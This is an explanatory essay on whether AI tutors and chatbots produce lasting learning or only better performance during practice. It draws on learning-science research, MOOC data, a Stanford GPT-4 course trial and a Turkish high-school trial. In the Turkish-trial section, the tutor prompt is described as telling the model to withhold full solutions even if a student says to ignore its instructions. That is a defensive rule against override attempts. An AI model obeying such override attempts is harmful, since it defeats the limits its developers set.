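# Do AI Tutors Produce Lasting Learning or Only the Appearance of Competence?

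## Learning, and the performance that can be mistaken for it

An AI tutor is a program that uses a large language model to teach. It usually answers a student's question with a hint or another question instead of the full solution. A general chatbot, such as ordinary ChatGPT, gives full answers on request. The same model can serve as either, because much of the difference lies in the developer's instructions. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, describes a version of ChatGPT that researchers programmed to give hints without revealing the answer.

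Researchers began building "cognitive tutors", programs that coach a student through a problem, in the 1980s, before tutors based on language models existed. In May 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, promoted its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution". The title alluded to a famous 1984 claim about how much a human tutor can achieve.

People often produce better work while using an AI tutor or chatbot, but this doesn't show whether they know more afterward. Psychologists distinguished between performance and learning long before chatbots existed.

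### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

*Learning Versus Performance*, a research review by Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), defines learning as changes in what a person knows or can do that survive a period without practice and carry over to new situations. Psychologists call this carrying over transfer. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it.

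Learning and performance can each occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats found food at the end each time. Others found none until day 11, and until then they made about as many errors as rats that never got any. Once food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had found it all along. They had been learning the maze before their performance showed it.

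Performance without much learning is the case that matters for AI tutors. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to calculate the volumes of several unfamiliar solids. One group practised in blocks, doing four problems on one solid before moving to the next, while the other did the same kinds of problem in a mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice. But on a test of new problems a week later, the mixed group solved 63 percent and the blocked group 20 percent. A student who has just done three problems on one solid already knows which formula the fourth one needs, so she doesn't practise choosing the formula, which she has to do on the test.

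In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) explain such reversals by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to the person's other knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and current performance depends only on retrieval strength. Recent exposure and cues in the surroundings raise retrieval strength quickly. Storage strength grows most when the memory has faded a little and the learner has to work to bring it back.

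Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow practice down but improve retention "desirable difficulties". They include spacing study over several days, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only for a learner who has the background to respond to it, and that many difficulties just get in the way. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a review, adds that the benefit of self-testing may depend on how much the material already demands of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. Educators use "productive struggle" in the same sense, to mean effort on a problem that is hard but within reach.

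Learners are bad at judging how well they have learned. *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill Enhances Learning* (Bjork and Bjork, 2019) describes an experiment in which people practised three keystroke patterns and predicted how well they would do the next day. Those who practised in blocks based their predictions on how smoothly practice had gone and were grossly overconfident, while those who practised in mixed order predicted much more accurately. In another experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles. Mixed study worked better for 78 percent of them, yet 78 percent said afterwards that blocked study had been as good or better. Even when researchers told participants that 90 percent of people do better with mixing, 60 percent still rated blocking at least as highly.

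### Two ways to practise factorising quadratics

Suppose a student has to factorise x² + 7x + 12, which means writing it as the product of two brackets. Working unaided, she has to remember that the answer will look like (x + a)(x + b), and that a and b must multiply to 12 and add to 7. She lists the pairs that multiply to 12 (1 and 12, 2 and 6, 3 and 4) and adds each pair, getting 13, 8 and 7. She writes (x + 3)(x + 4) and multiplies out to check.

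The next exercise is x² − x − 12. She tries the same numbers with one minus sign, writes (x − 3)(x + 4), and multiplies out to get x² + x − 12, which has the wrong middle sign. She works out why and finds that the larger number needs the minus: (x + 3)(x − 4). This takes several minutes and leaves a crossing-out on the page. She learns something about signs that she could not have learned from the first exercise, and she discovers that she is shaky on them.

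With a general chatbot, the same student types in the first expression and reads (x + 3)(x + 4). She may notice that 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and add to 7, and the answer makes sense to her. She copies it and types in the next one. At most she has recognised a correct answer and checked it. The program recalled, searched and chose the signs, and she never made the mistake that would have shown her what she did not understand. Her page has no crossings-out, and a teacher who compared the two pages would probably give this one the higher mark.

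Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. Whether it harms learning depends on which work the student hands over. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division loses little physics, but one who has an AI tutor solve the problem hands over the steps the exercise is meant to train. Bjork and Bjork (2011) write that when you look up an answer you could have produced yourself, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity."

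It matters a great deal whether she could have produced the answer. If she has no idea how to begin, she will learn nothing from staring at x² + 7x + 12 for twenty minutes, and a full solution may be just what she needs, provided she studies it and does the next exercise alone. An AI tutor is meant to help students who fall between these cases. It might ask her which pairs of numbers multiply to 12, leaving her to add, choose and check. But the hint also does a step for her, because she no longer has to remember to start with the product. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an older experiment in which people learned to track a target with a joystick, some with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training but worse than the unguided group six weeks later. This gives some reason to think that a tutor that always supplies the first step may leave students unable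 to find it themselves.

### How competence appears without learning

Good work done with AI assistance is the clearest example of performance that can be mistaken for learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which undergraduates gave each other better feedback on their work with AI assistance, but the improvement diminished when the researchers removed the assistance. Assisted performance is real and may be all that an employer wants, but a teacher can infer little about the student from it.

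People can also become more confident in their knowledge without knowing more. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs that required more from the student. Users of the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest gains. People also misjudge how well they perform with AI help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test. AI help raised scores by about 3 points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

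Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. In a 704-person experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Every group underestimated its scores by an average of between half a question and one question, and the groups with AI did not differ reliably from the group without it.

Grades and certificates can also be mistaken for learning, and other people trust them long after the work is done. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed some 3.2 million learning interactions recorded over ten years on the online mathematics platform ALEKS. After the release of ChatGPT, as FutureEd's *From the Field* reports, students got more word problems right when unsupervised but fewer right in supervised exams, where their success rate fell to about 60 percent. Performance on graphing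 problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot, did not decline, which is evidence against a general decline in mathematical ability. The researchers could not see whether any particular student used AI, so the link to chatbots is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Students report a similar gap. In the survey behind *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 74.7 percent said that generative AI had improved their assignment grades, while 61.4 percent said it had improved their exam grades.

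All these examples concern skill formation, which means gaining a new skill. Skill loss, or deskilling, is the decline of a skill a person already had, as when a professional hands a task to a machine for years and then has to do it by hand. The two require different evidence, because a study of beginners cannot show what experts forget. Both matter for people who must check AI systems. MIT Horizon's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI* points out that judging whether an output is good, poor or plain wrong often takes a fair amount of learning. A beginner who never formed the skill and an expert who lost it can therefore miss the same error.

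### Measuring what a tutor adds

Researchers prefer randomized trials for finding out whether a tool caused a gain. In a trial of 200 students, for example, 100 are chosen at random and offered an AI tutor, while the other 100, the control group, carry on as usual. Because the split is random, the groups should be similar in ability and motivation, apart from chance differences that matter less as the groups get larger. A clear difference in their later scores is then good evidence of the tutor's effect.

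Researchers report the difference as an effect size, measured in standard deviations (SD), so that they can compare trials that used different tests. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. Suppose the control group averages 60 points with an SD of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score between 40 and 80. If the other group averages 62, the gain is 2 points, or 0.1 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A gain of 0.3 SD is 6 points and would move the same student to about the 62nd.

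An effect size measured in SDs depends on how much students' scores vary. A 2-point gain is an effect of 0.2 SD among very similar students, whose scores have an SD of only 10, but a smaller effect among students whose scores vary more. Small trials with carefully chosen students can therefore show larger effects than large trials even when the students learn exactly as much.

Suppose only 40 of the 100 students offered a tutor use it, and each of them gains 5 points. The average gain over all 100 is 2 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone who got the offer. It includes the 60 who ignored the tutor because the 40 who chose to use it are probably keener than the rest. Comparing only those 40 with the whole control group would mix the effect of their keenness with the effect of the tutor. A small intention-to-treat effect can mean a weak tutor or low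 take-up, and researchers need usage records to tell which.

Khan's title refers to a claim that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom made in these units. He wrote in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. On the imaginary test above, the average would rise from 60 to 100.

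According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Bloom's evidence came essentially from the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned schoolchildren to ordinary classes, to tutors, or to "mastery learning" (ordinary classes plus quizzes and corrective feedback). The tutored children beat the ordinary classes by about two standard deviations, but the experiments lasted only three weeks, and the tests covered only the topic taught in that time, which the researchers chose because it was new to the children. The tutored children also got extra feedback and a second quiz whenever they scored below a set mark. The mastery-learning children gained about 1.1 standard deviations without a tutor, so roughly half of the tutoring effect seems to have come from testing and feedback.

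Later trials found a much smaller benefit from tutoring. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD. That is still large for education research, where most programmes achieve 0.1 SD or less. The effect is also smaller in larger programmes. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found an average of 0.42 SD across 265 trials of human tutoring. Among American programmes measured by standardized tests, the average was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Larger programmes tended to have more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring.

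One widely cited estimate puts the benefit of chatbots at 0.7 SD, more than twice the average for human tutors. It comes from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) covering 69 experiments with ChatGPT and similar tools. The meta-analysis set out to measure "student learning", but Yan and colleagues object that the figure probably reflects success on the immediate task. The test conditions support their objection. According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a researcher's blog post, 51 of the studies were used to estimate performance. Nine of these let students use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether students could, and only nine clearly prohibited it.

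## Massive open online courses: who enrolled, who finished and what they learned

About ten years before Khan's talk, people made similar promises about massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which anyone can join, usually for free. Most consist of short video lectures, computer-marked exercises and a discussion forum. Coursera, a company, and edX, a platform that Harvard and MIT set up, both began building catalogues in 2012, which *The New York Times* called the "Year of the MOOC". The early hopes have faded, but edX logged every click, so researchers could study who enrolled, who stayed and, less often, what students learned.

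### Enrolment and completion

Daphne Koller, a co-founder of Coursera, called the plan a "blue ocean strategy", a business-school phrase for finding customers no competitor serves. These would be people with little access to higher education, who would study free with the world's best universities and prove their skills on computer-marked tests. Some of them would pay for a certificate. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) compared this plan with the records of every MOOC that Harvard and MIT taught on edX up to May 2018, which cover 565 runs of 261 courses and 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people.

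On average, 52 percent of the people who registered for a course never opened it. Most newcomers did not come back for another course either. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38 percent registered for something the following year. For the newcomers of 2015–16, the largest group at 1.1 million, the figure was 12 percent, and for those of 2016–17 it was about 10 percent. (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente write 7 percent for 2016–17 in the article itself, but the counts in their supplement work out to 10.)

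Few of these people came from the places Koller had in mind. The United Nations rates countries on an index of health, schooling and living standards. In 2017–18, countries rated "very high" accounted for 56 percent of enrolments and 69 percent of certificates, while those rated "low" accounted for 3 percent of enrolments and 1.4 percent of certificates. The low-rated countries' share of certificates had been 4.6 percent in the first year.

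Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente counted a course as completed when a student earned a passing grade. They measured completion separately for everyone who opened a course, people who said in a survey that they meant to finish, and people who paid to enter the certificate track.

| Year | Everyone who opened the course | Meant to finish | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
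| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

Completion rates for everyone who enrolled are a little unfair to MOOCs, because joining was free and many people signed up to look around or to check what they already knew. But more than four in five people who said they meant to finish did not, and in most years about half of those who paid did not finish either. Six years of work on the courses had not raised any of these completion rates much.

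Paying learners finished far more often than the rest, but charging everyone would not necessarily have raised completion, because people who pay have often already decided to finish. In 2017–18, payers were under 5 percent of the people who opened a course and about 70 percent of those who passed. By the end of 2018, all the main providers had moved into online master's degrees for professionals, who already had an education and could afford more. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente called this history a cautionary tale for future education technologies, possibly including artificial intelligence.

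Completion is only a rough sign of learning. A nurse who joins a statistics course for the two weeks on sampling and then leaves has learned what she wanted, but she counts as a dropout. A physics teacher who passes introductory mechanics counts as a success but may have learned nothing new.

### Prompts that worked in a few courses

Researchers tried to raise completion with short writing exercises in the survey that learners filled in before a course. Stanford News (2017) described early experiments in a Stanford computer science MOOC with 2,286 learners and a Harvard public policy MOOC with 1,165. An "affirmation" exercise, meant to ease learners' worry that people like them do not belong in such a course, raised completion among learners in less-developed countries from 17 percent to 41 percent. But only 16 percent of the Stanford learners, about 370 people, were in those countries, so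 the estimate rested on a small group.

Planning exercises looked promising too. When Yeomans and Reich (2017) asked some students in three Harvard courses to write down their plans, those students were more likely to finish. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), a study of 60,000 students had found that long-term planning raised completion by up to 29 percent among committed learners who were fluent in English.

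*Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports a later trial of five such exercises, run over two and a half years in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford with 269,169 registered students. The researchers assigned students at random to one of the exercises or to none and registered their predictions before seeing the data. They expected medium to large effects, but none of the exercises significantly raised completion overall.

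The planning exercises raised activity in the first few weeks, but the effect then faded. Having students write about how the course reflected their values raised completion in less-developed countries by almost 3 percent, but only in courses where learners from those countries had been finishing much less often than others. In some courses without such a gap, it lowered their completion rate. The researchers also used machine learning to pick the best exercise for each student, but this worked no better than picking at random or giving no exercise.

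Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that moving from a handful of courses to hundreds can shrink an average effect about tenfold. Gains from human tutoring also shrink in larger programmes, though less sharply. Part of the reason may be that people do the exercise badly when nobody has chosen a setting that suits it. In *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?*, Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that learners whose plans named a time of day for studying were more likely to finish, but only 25 percent had named one. This is a correlation, and people who can reserve their mornings for a course probably have fewer competing demands.

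### What the people who stayed learned

Colvin, Champaign and colleagues gave students the same mostly conceptual questions at the start and end of an MIT mechanics course in the summer of 2013 (*Learning in an Introductory Physics MOOC*, 2014). About 17,000 people signed up, 1,500 were on track to pass after the second assignment, and 1,030 earned certificates.

Physics teachers measure progress on such questions by the normalized gain, which is the share of the missing points that a class recovers:

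gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that averages 40 percent before a course and 58 percent after it has gained 18 of the 60 points it lacked, a gain of 0.30. The MOOC learners' gain was 0.31. An earlier survey of about 60 school and university classes had found typical gains of 0.23 for traditional lecture courses, slightly below the MOOC's, and 0.48 for courses in which students interact more, clearly above it. MOOC learners with weak preparation gained about as much as those with strong preparation, although critics had feared that only the well prepared could learn this way.

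The analysis could include only people who answered the same questions on both the first and final tests. For the questions on force and motion, this meant 419 people, about 2.5 percent of those who had signed up, and Colvin and colleagues acknowledge that the dropouts may well have been learning less. The learners also took both tests at home with access to the course materials and the internet, and they looked things up in the course more often during the final test than during the first. Colvin and colleagues accept this and define learning as better answers "with, rather than without, outside assistance". The gain therefore measures assisted performance, and some of it may be skill at finding the right page.

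The same study compared the MOOC learners with 35 students in an MIT classroom who did many of the same homework problems. The classroom students had four hours a week of small-group teaching but did not improve relative to the online learners over the term. Most of the class were retaking mechanics after doing badly the previous autumn, while the online learners were older, had more education and had chosen to take the course, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the teaching from differences between the students.

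*Online education platforms scale college STEM instruction with equivalent learning outcomes at lower cost* (Chirikov, Semenova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 325 students at three Russian universities studied online, in person, or in a blend of online lectures and in-person classes. Final exam scores were similar in all three groups, though the students who studied only online were somewhat less satisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a separate measure from learning, and both are separate from completion.

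The students in the Russian trial were working towards a university degree, so they had far more reason to keep going than someone who joins a free course out of curiosity. Even degree students typically do worse online than on campus, according to research summarised by Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, with the largest problems among students from low-income families and those who are the first in their family to attend college. The trial is good evidence that online lectures can match a classroom, but weak evidence about students who study without much support.

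### Doing exercises and watching videos

Some parts of an online course seem to teach much more than others. In *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015) studied a psychology MOOC that Georgia Tech ran on Coursera in 2013. Alongside the video lectures, learners could register for interactive exercises from Carnegie Mellon University. These gave hints and responded to particular misconceptions, much as older cognitive tutors did. Of the 27,720 people who registered for the course, 1,154 took the final exam.

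Koedinger and colleagues split the exam-takers who had registered for the exercises at the median number of exercises done, pages read and videos watched. People who did many exercises averaged about 94 points on the course quizzes, whether or not they also read and watched a lot. People who did few exercises but read or watched a lot averaged about 80, and those who did little of anything averaged 62. In a statistical model of the same data, one standard deviation more exercises went with quiz scores 0.44 SD higher, compared with about 0.065 SD for one standard deviation more watching or reading. Extra time does not explain the advantage of exercises over reading, because learners spent an average of 21.6 hours on exercises and 25.0 hours on reading.

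The sixfold difference applies only to the quizzes, though, and their questions came from the Carnegie Mellon team's own question banks. On the final exam, which the course professor wrote separately, the advantage was smaller, though exercises still mattered most. People who did many exercises averaged about 28 out of 40, those who did few but read or watched a lot about 26, and those who did little of any activity 23. Of the people who watched many videos but did few exercises, 38 percent did poorly, against 13 percent of those who did many exercises but watched few videos. Excellent results were most common among people in the top quarter for both exercises and videos, at 31 percent, against about 15 percent of those in the top quarter for only one. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that some exam questions covered material that appeared only in the lectures.

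The exercises weren't assigned at random, either. Motivated students probably do more of them and also score higher for other reasons, and the model could adjust for prior knowledge but not for motivation. The direction of the result is still believable, because experiments on self-testing have found effects in the same direction, but its size is much less certain. The comparison is still suggestive for AI tutors, since reading a chatbot's finished solution is more like watching a lecture than doing an exercise.

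### Weeks and months after the course

There is very little evidence about what MOOC learners still know months later. Davis, Kizilcec and colleagues (2018) came closest to measuring this in *Scaling Effective Learning Strategies*, when they invited learners from a geoscience MOOC to answer questions two weeks after it ended. Participants had kept about two-thirds of what they had learned. To the researchers' surprise, learners who had failed the course did about as well as those who had passed. However, only volunteers answered, and learners who fail a course but still take a test on it two weeks later are unusual among those who fail.

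The main purpose of the study was to bring self-testing into the course. Some of the more than 500 learners saw pop-up quiz questions on earlier material next to the lecture videos, while the others got only general advice to test themselves. The questions had no effect on learning or engagement. Self-testing is one of the best-supported techniques in the psychology of learning, but learners could close the pop-ups without answering, and many did not take up the practice.

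In *Learning Transfer*, Chen, Davis and colleagues followed learners for longer and looked at how they used a skill instead of testing them on it. The course they studied taught functional programming, a style of writing software, in late 2014. It had 37,485 registrations, and about 5 percent of learners completed it. The researchers used email addresses to match a third of the learners to accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They read the learners' public code up to July 2015, nearly seven months after the course ended. A little over 8 percent of engaged learners had put the new style into practice.

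That figure is hard to judge. It misses private code, and a programmer may understand functional programming but have no use for it at work. But some of the 8 percent may have joined because they were about to use it anyway. In a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, training professionals estimated that 62 percent of employees apply workplace training immediately and 34 percent still do so after a year. Those numbers are the professionals' impressions, though, and employees usually train for a task they already have.

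### GPT-4 in a Stanford programming course

In 2023 researchers added a chatbot to Code in Place, Stanford's large, free introductory programming course, which has videos, homework and weekly classes led by human teachers. After the first week, 5,831 students from 146 countries were still active. The researchers randomly selected 3,581 of them and offered them a chat window running GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, *The GPT Surprise*, 2024). The other 2,250 got no offer. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to give away homework answers. They told students about it by email, and a short handout explained its benefits and its risks, including false answers and possible harm to learning.

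Nine days later every student could take an optional four-hour exam with five programming problems. Offering the new feature lowered the share who took the exam from about 48.4 percent to 44.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and the result remains statistically significant after correcting for the fifteen tests that the researchers ran. Homework completion in week six fell by 4.6 percentage points. These declines were unexpected because new features usually make students more active for a while, as earlier additions to the same course had.

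Using the chatbot can't be the main cause of the drop, since only 14.2 percent of the students with access had used it before the exam. (School and university students have also made little use of Khanmigo in Tennessee and of a course chatbot in Maryland.) The email or the handout seems to have put people off. Nie and colleagues suggest that some students came to doubt whether programming jobs would still exist. Almost half of the class had said they wanted such a job, and the drop was concentrated among people aged 23 to 40 and people with a little programming experience. Alternatively, students who mistrust AI may have lost some trust in the course. The trial couldn't test either explanation.

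In the poorest countries, by contrast, offering students the chatbot seemed to increase exam-taking. There, 42.3 percent of students offered it took the exam, compared with 27.5 percent of the others, but the comparison included only 180 students and the difference was not significant after correction. The gap amounts to about 16 students, and only 16 of the 111 students with access used the chatbot, so its use could explain the whole gap only if every user took an exam they would otherwise have skipped.

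The effect on learning is harder to estimate. Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 averaged 87.0 and those not offered it averaged 86.1. Nie and colleagues also estimated the effect on adopters, the students who used GPT-4. Comparing adopters directly with the control group would also reflect their keenness, so the researchers assumed instead that the offer affected scores only through use. Under that assumption, the whole difference between the two groups comes from the adopters, and dividing it by their share of the offered group gives the average effect on them. About a fifth of the exam-takers in the offered group had used the chatbot, so the estimate is 0.91 divided by 0.20, or about 4.5 points. When the researchers also used a model to fill in likely scores for students who had skipped the exam, the estimate rose to 6.9 points, or 0.40 SD. Its 90 percent interval runs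 from 0.3 to 14.1, and the result was not significant after correction.

The assumption is doubtful here, because the offer changed who took the exam. About 9 percent of the students who would otherwise have taken it stayed away. If those students would have scored 10 points below the average, their absence would have raised the offered group's average by about one point, enough to account for the whole difference. The filled-in scores correct for this only if the students' earlier records capture why they stayed away. Students also took the exam online, where the researchers couldn't see whether they used ChatGPT, although only about 2 percent said in a survey that they had used it outside the course. The trial is good evidence that offering a chatbot can reduce participation, but weak evidence that the chatbot taught anyone programming.

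The randomized comparison shows that offering students the GPT-4 chatbot reduced exam-taking overall. Yet among students with access, 62.4 percent of those who used the chatbot took the exam, against 41.1 percent of those who did not, and the users scored slightly higher, 88.4 to 86.6. The users had already been attending more classes before the chatbot became available. Without a control group, a course team might well have concluded that the chatbot kept students going. A provider that compares its active users with everyone else is likely to make the same mistake.

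## GPT-4 in Turkish mathematics classes

The Stanford trial gave little evidence about learning because students could skip the exam, and those who took it did so at home. In autumn 2023 researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere avoided both problems by working inside a Turkish high school. Students practised mathematics in class, some with GPT-4, and then took a closed-book exam while their teacher watched. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) that an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Their working paper of July 2024, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions they gave the model and every practice and exam problem.

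### Three ways to practise the same problems

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as probability or the equations of lines, and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through four or five practice problems and had up to half an hour for an exam without books, notes or laptops. Teachers had written each exam problem to match a practice problem closely. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

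Only the practice period differed between the groups. The control group used textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops that showed only a chat window. One group used GPT Base, a general chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the other used GPT Tutor, an AI tutor built on the same model. The two tools differed in their prompts, the hidden instructions that the researchers gave the model.

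The GPT Base prompt contained the current problem and told the model to tutor the student, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully". A student who typed "what is the answer?" usually got a full solution.

The GPT Tutor prompt was much longer. For a practice problem on finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, it gave the model the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps: find the slope of the given line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation through the point, and simplify. It also listed a likely mistake, taking the slope to be 2, with a suggested reply. If a student had made no start, the model was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

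The rest of the prompt applied to every problem. The model had to ask for the student's work before helping, start with the smallest useful hint, and never give the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions. But it had to tell students whether their answers were right.

On the matching exam problem, students had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. They could not reuse their practice answers. They had to find the slope of the given line, 1/2, and know that a perpendicular line has slope −2.

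The school already placed students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. The researchers used a program to assign whole classes to the three groups for all four sessions, balancing the groups and allowing for the limited number of laptops. Assigning whole classes kept students with and without GPT-4 in separate rooms. But classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike, so results from fifty classes are much less certain than results from 1,000 students assigned individually would be.

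### Scores with the tool and without it

The main analysis covers 839 students, with 320 in the control group, 242 using GPT Base and 277 using GPT Tutor. Independent graders marked the papers. In the table, the control scores are averages out of 100. The other rows add each tool's estimated effect to the control average, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders, sessions and year groups.

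| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The percentages sound large partly because the problems were hard and the control group scored low. GPT Tutor's 127 percent gain in practice is 36 points, and GPT Base's 17 percent loss on the exam is 5.4 points. That loss is about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

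The GPT Tutor result shows apparent competence more clearly than the harm from GPT Base, which most accounts of the trial stress. On the practice problems, GPT Tutor classes scored 64 and classes without AI scored 28, so a teacher who saw only those scores would conclude that the GPT Tutor students understood the topic far better. But the two groups scored the same on an exam with closely matched problems. As far as the exam could detect, students kept none of the 36 points they had gained with the tutor's help. Scores fell by 33 points between practice and exam in the GPT Tutor classes and by 15 in the GPT Base classes, so GPT Tutor's practice scores were more misleading even though it did less harm.

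GPT Tutor improved practice performance by about 1.26 standard deviations, more than four times the average effect of human tutoring in the trials that Nickow and colleagues pooled. A company could honestly report that figure if it measured its tutor by how well students did while using it.

The average student got less than a third of the marks on the exam, so it may have been too hard to measure what students had learned. But it did separate strong students from weak ones, since students whose grades the year before were one standard deviation higher scored about 15 points more. It would therefore probably have detected a good part of a 36-point advantage if students had kept it. Because nobody took a test before the session, the exam can't show how much any group learned, only that GPT Tutor's students learned about as much as students with a textbook.

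Both tools also narrowed the spread of practice scores, and GPT Base helped weaker students most. On the exam, however, the spread was no narrower than in the control classes.

The size of the harm from GPT Base is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The researchers' preregistered comparison of simple averages gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. Other versions of the adjusted analysis give losses of 4.1 to 6.9 points. Donohue and Christensen (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a student-style exercise that shares the working paper's title, first simulated the trial. In March 2026 they added a re-analysis of the data that Bastani and colleagues had released, and they reproduced the main estimates exactly. Their 95 percent interval for GPT Base is a loss of 1.0 to 9.8 points.

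For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.2. A gain of 2.2 points is about 0.08 SD, which would be respectable for a large education programme. The trial is therefore compatible with a small benefit, but not with one close to what the practice scores implied.

### What students believed and what they typed

After each exam, the students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. GPT Base students gave themselves about the same ratings as the control group, although they had scored lower. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than control students rated theirs, and they found the practice more useful, although their scores were no higher. They did not report learning significantly more from the session as a whole.

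The students gave these ratings after taking the exam on their own, and even that experience had not corrected their impressions. The overconfident learners in the keystroke experiment, by contrast, were predicting how they would do on a later test.

Students with GPT Base were also willing to give up over two minutes more exam time than the control group in return for GPT-4's help, and students with GPT Tutor nearly four minutes more. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that students may overvalue the tools, but a student who wanted marks would be right to give up the time, since GPT-4 would have raised her score.

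The researchers also kept every message and grouped each student's first message on each problem by type. With GPT Base, the two most common types in every session were pasting in the question and asking outright for the answer. Together they made up 49 to 68 percent of first messages, while requests for help made up 8 to 15 percent. Students using GPT Tutor changed their behavior as they got used to it. By the fourth session, 24 percent of their first messages were proposed answers, 22 percent were requests for help, and 13 percent repeated the question. GPT Tutor students sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer on the program per session than GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes.

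These records show that the prompt changed what students did, but they are weaker evidence that students were thinking harder. Many requests for help used the same stock sentence. Because GPT Tutor confirmed right answers, a student could also keep proposing answers until it accepted one. Some of the "attempted answers" were probably honest attempts and others guesses, and a message such as "the answer is 456" could be either.

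### Copied answers and wrong answers

GPT Base might have harmed students because they copied its answers without doing the work, or because its mistakes taught them wrong methods. To find out how often it erred, the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51 percent of the time. In 42 percent of its replies the method was wrong, and in 8 percent the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

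The researchers then compared problems that GPT-4 often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. GPT Base students scored about 36 points higher than the control group, who had only a textbook, on a practice problem that the model always solved correctly, and about 9 points lower on one where its method was always wrong. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as errors in method. High-school students should catch an arithmetic error more easily than a wrong method, so it seems many did not check the solutions at all.

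If GPT-4's mistakes had taught students wrong methods, the students should have done especially badly on exam problems matched to the practice problems it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of method. They concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", and the students' messages support this conclusion.

The same analysis leaves some room for GPT-4's errors to matter, though. The estimated exam loss is 3.5 points on problems where GPT-4 made no errors, and the remaining 2 points or so of the average loss are associated with its errors. Taken at face value, these estimates would attribute roughly two-thirds of the harm to copying and one-third to errors. But none of them is precise, and the 3.5-point loss alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

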